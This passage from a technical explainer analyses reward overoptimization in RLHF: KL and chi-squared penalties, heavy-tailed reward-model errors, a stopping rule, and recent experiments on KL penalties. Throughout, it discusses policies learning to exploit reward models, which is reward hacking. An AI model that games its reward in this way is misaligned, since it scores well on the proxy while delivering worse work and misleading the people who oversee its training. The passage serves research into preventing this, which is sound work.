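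|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 |

For the language model, both penalties prevented a large loss. The difference between them is small compared with the spread of the KL runs (standard deviation 0.27). The researchers selected each coefficient by its true reward, so a developer without access to the true reward might do worse. The larger reward model was also an imperfect standard, and the researchers did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could exploit it with enough optimization.

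The insulin task shows why results for single-step decisions don't carry over to longer ones. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions is equivalent to a penalty on the states the policy reaches when there is only one step, but over many steps only the penalty on states reflects this harm.

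### Low error on the starting policy's answers

Even if a reward model's average error is small, maximizing its reward can produce a bad policy. Suppose a policy gives an exploit once in 10,000 answers and a good answer the rest of the time. The good answer is worth 0.9, and the reward model scores it correctly. The exploit is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 1. The mean squared error on this policy's answers is only 0.0001, yet the policy with the highest proxy reward always gives the exploit and earns no true reward. Making the exploit rarer in the original policy brings the error as close to zero as we like without changing this result.

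The KL penalty reduces the damage by limiting how common a rare answer can become. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, $Z$ is at least 1, so the penalized optimum makes no answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. The average absolute error can therefore grow by at most the same factor. This bound is useful at $\beta=0.25$ if the initial error is small, since the factor is about 55, but at $\beta=0.05$ the factor is about 485 million and the bound is worthless as a guarantee.

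The actual result can be much better than this limit. In the example, the exploit's share is 0.07% at $\beta=0.05$, because the good answer scores nearly as well and its share also grows. At $\beta=0.01$, the exploit's share is 69%.

A reward model's accuracy thus depends on how strongly the developer intends to optimize it. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use an error measure that takes this into account:

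$$\varepsilon_t=\frac1t\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_0}\!\left[e^{t\,(r_T(a)-r_P(a))^2}\right].$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean squared error, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any answer. In the three-answer example, it rises from 0.06 near $t=0$ to 0.33 at $t=4$ and 0.70 at $t=10$. The reward model doesn't change, but rare large errors get more weight as optimization gets stronger.

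Aminian and colleagues apply this to a softer form of best-of-$n$ selection, which picks one of the $n$ answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. They find that this softer selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues (a different group from the Huang and colleagues discussed above), which shows that ordinary best-of-$n$ selection overoptimizes at large $n$ for a fixed reward error and also proposes a chi-squared penalty.

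### Errors with heavy tails

So far, scores have had a fixed upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what can happen without one. It writes the proxy as true reward plus an error and considers how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$ with $c>0$, and light-tailed otherwise.

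Their first theorem is that a heavy-tailed distribution can be changed to have an arbitrarily large mean while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small. The change makes extreme values slightly more frequent. Suppose the new policy gives answers with an error above $x$ with probability $10/x$ and otherwise behaves as before. The table shows the KL divergence for a power-law tail, where the original policy's probability of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-3}$, and for an exponential tail, where it is $e^{-x}$.

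| $x$ | New chance of an error above $x$ | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average error rises by about 15 with the power-law tail and about 10 with the exponential tail. The KL divergence needed for this rise goes to zero with the power-law tail as the extreme answers become more extreme, but stays near 10 with the exponential tail.

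In the power-law case, the true reward hardly changes because the new policy nearly always gives the same answers as before. More generally, if true reward is light-tailed, its average must approach its starting value as the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this result, in which the proxy reward is enormous but the policy is no better than it was before training.

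The formula for the penalized optimum fails in this case too. The best achievable value of the objective is $\beta\log Z$, and $Z$ is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward, so the objective has no maximum, however large $\beta$ is.

This proves that harmful policies exist close to the starting policy, but not that training finds them. A policy gradient learns from sampled answers, and an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance will not appear. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which might allow true reward to rise.

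### Why light tails are not enough

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of the true reward. In that case, $e^{r_P/\beta}$ is $e^{r_T/\beta}$ times a factor for the error, so the optimal policy under the KL penalty reweights true reward and error separately. If $Z$ is finite, the average true reward is the same as if training had used the true reward with the same $\beta$, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

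They obtain the same contrast for a filter that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. When errors are independent, raising the threshold returns the kept answers' average true reward to the starting average if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, but increases it without limit if they are very light-tailed.

Light-tailed errors guarantee that true reward keeps growing only if the errors are independent of it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores answers with a true reward beyond ±1 exactly, but adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to the rest. Its scores are correct on average at every level of true reward, and its errors have light tails. Yet the highest scores go mostly to answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 and large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give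 the limit of the average true reward as 0. It should be 1, because the better answers within that range are still more likely to pass a high threshold, but true reward stops growing in either case.

To find out which case applies to real reward models, they examined Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, also 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were light-tailed.

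Random sampling reveals little about extremely rare answers, so the study also included a search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best ones were so improbable that using one in 1% of answers produced a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the opposite, a large rise in score for a small KL divergence. A stronger search might still find worse cases, because this one could test only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

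If these results are typical, heavy tails don't explain the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the more likely cause. The three-answer example is a simple case of this dependence, with bounded scores and a large error on one bad answer.

When rewards are bounded, a tiny KL divergence cannot cause an enormous loss. For rewards between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues use a standard inequality to limit the gain in true reward to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, and the same limit applies to losses. But this limit guarantees that success falls by no more than five percentage points only if the KL divergence is at most 0.005, and in the three-answer example it is already 0.94 at the peak.

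### Stopping before the reward can fall

Developers can stop training early instead of penalizing movement. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the rise and fall in true reward through the flat sides of the region of possible policies, and it gives a rule for when to stop. The rule assumes the developer knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

For a single-step decision with one prompt, we can subtract from each reward function its unweighted average over all possible answers, then calculate the angle between the results. In the three-answer example, the proxy rewards become (−0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and the true rewards become (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), so the angle is $\theta\approx71°$.

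Let $\tilde r_P$ be the centred proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that when training moves from policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$, some true reward within the angle $\theta$ falls exactly when

$$\frac{V_P(\pi')-V_P(\pi)}{\|\pi'-\pi\|}<\sin\theta\,\|\tilde r_P\|.$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance the policy moves, with distance measured in the probabilities. When this value is low, most of the movement is in directions the proxy doesn't reward, where the true reward might be falling. Training should stop as soon as the next step satisfies the inequality.

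For the three-answer example, the right side is 0.707. The gain starts at 0.748 along the path that raises the proxy fastest per unit of distance. It drops to 0.141 at the corner described earlier, where the plain wrong answer disappears. The rule stops training there, with success at 48%, its highest value on the path.

On the natural-gradient path, the gain per unit of distance starts at 0.654, so the rule stops training before the first step. The rule must prevent a fall in every true reward within 71° of the proxy. One of these rewards gives 1 to the exploit answer, 0.375 to the plain wrong answer and 0 to the correct one, and it would fall as soon as training began. Stopping at the start prevents that fall but loses a possible gain of 39 points.

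Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as moving through a grid, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of task. They had expected the loss to depend on the angle, and it did seem to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

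The rule would be hard to apply to a language model. The centred rewards give every possible answer equal weight, and nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so the angle would mostly measure how well the reward model ranks gibberish. A developer who underestimates the angle loses the guarantee, and one who overestimates it stops training earlier than necessary.

### Recent tests of the KL penalty

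Developers disagree about whether the penalty is worth having. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that GRPO originally included one to prevent reward hacking, but that recent work, including by the GLM-4.5 and OLMo teams, sometimes leaves it out.

Experimental results also differ on whether a stronger KL penalty reduces reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all resulted in similar levels of reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge.

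The range of weights could explain part of this disagreement. If scores run from 0 to 1, even $\beta=0.1$ lets the probability of the best-scoring answer, relative to the worst, grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In the three-answer example, the optimum for every weight up to 0.1 is well past the peak. A weight of 0.1 may be strong or weak in a real training run, depending on the scale of the scores, so testing weights only up to 0.1 doesn't rule out a benefit from stronger ones. But stronger penalties give up more of the improvement training could achieve.

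A penalty can also hurt training that would have gone well without one. If a grader gives correct answers and accepted errors the same score, the penalized optimum preserves the starting ratio between them, as the natural gradient does. In the earlier example, which starts with 20% correct answers and 10% accepted errors, this 2:1 ratio keeps success below 67%, whereas the vanilla gradient without a penalty would have raised it towards 100%.

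*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found this drawback in a controlled experiment on reward hacking. In one setting, training without a penalty suppressed the accepted errors, and accuracy reached 97.8%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed the suppression and lowered accuracy to 82.1%, on average over ten runs. In other settings, accepted errors became more common during training, so returning to the starting proportions would have been an improvement.
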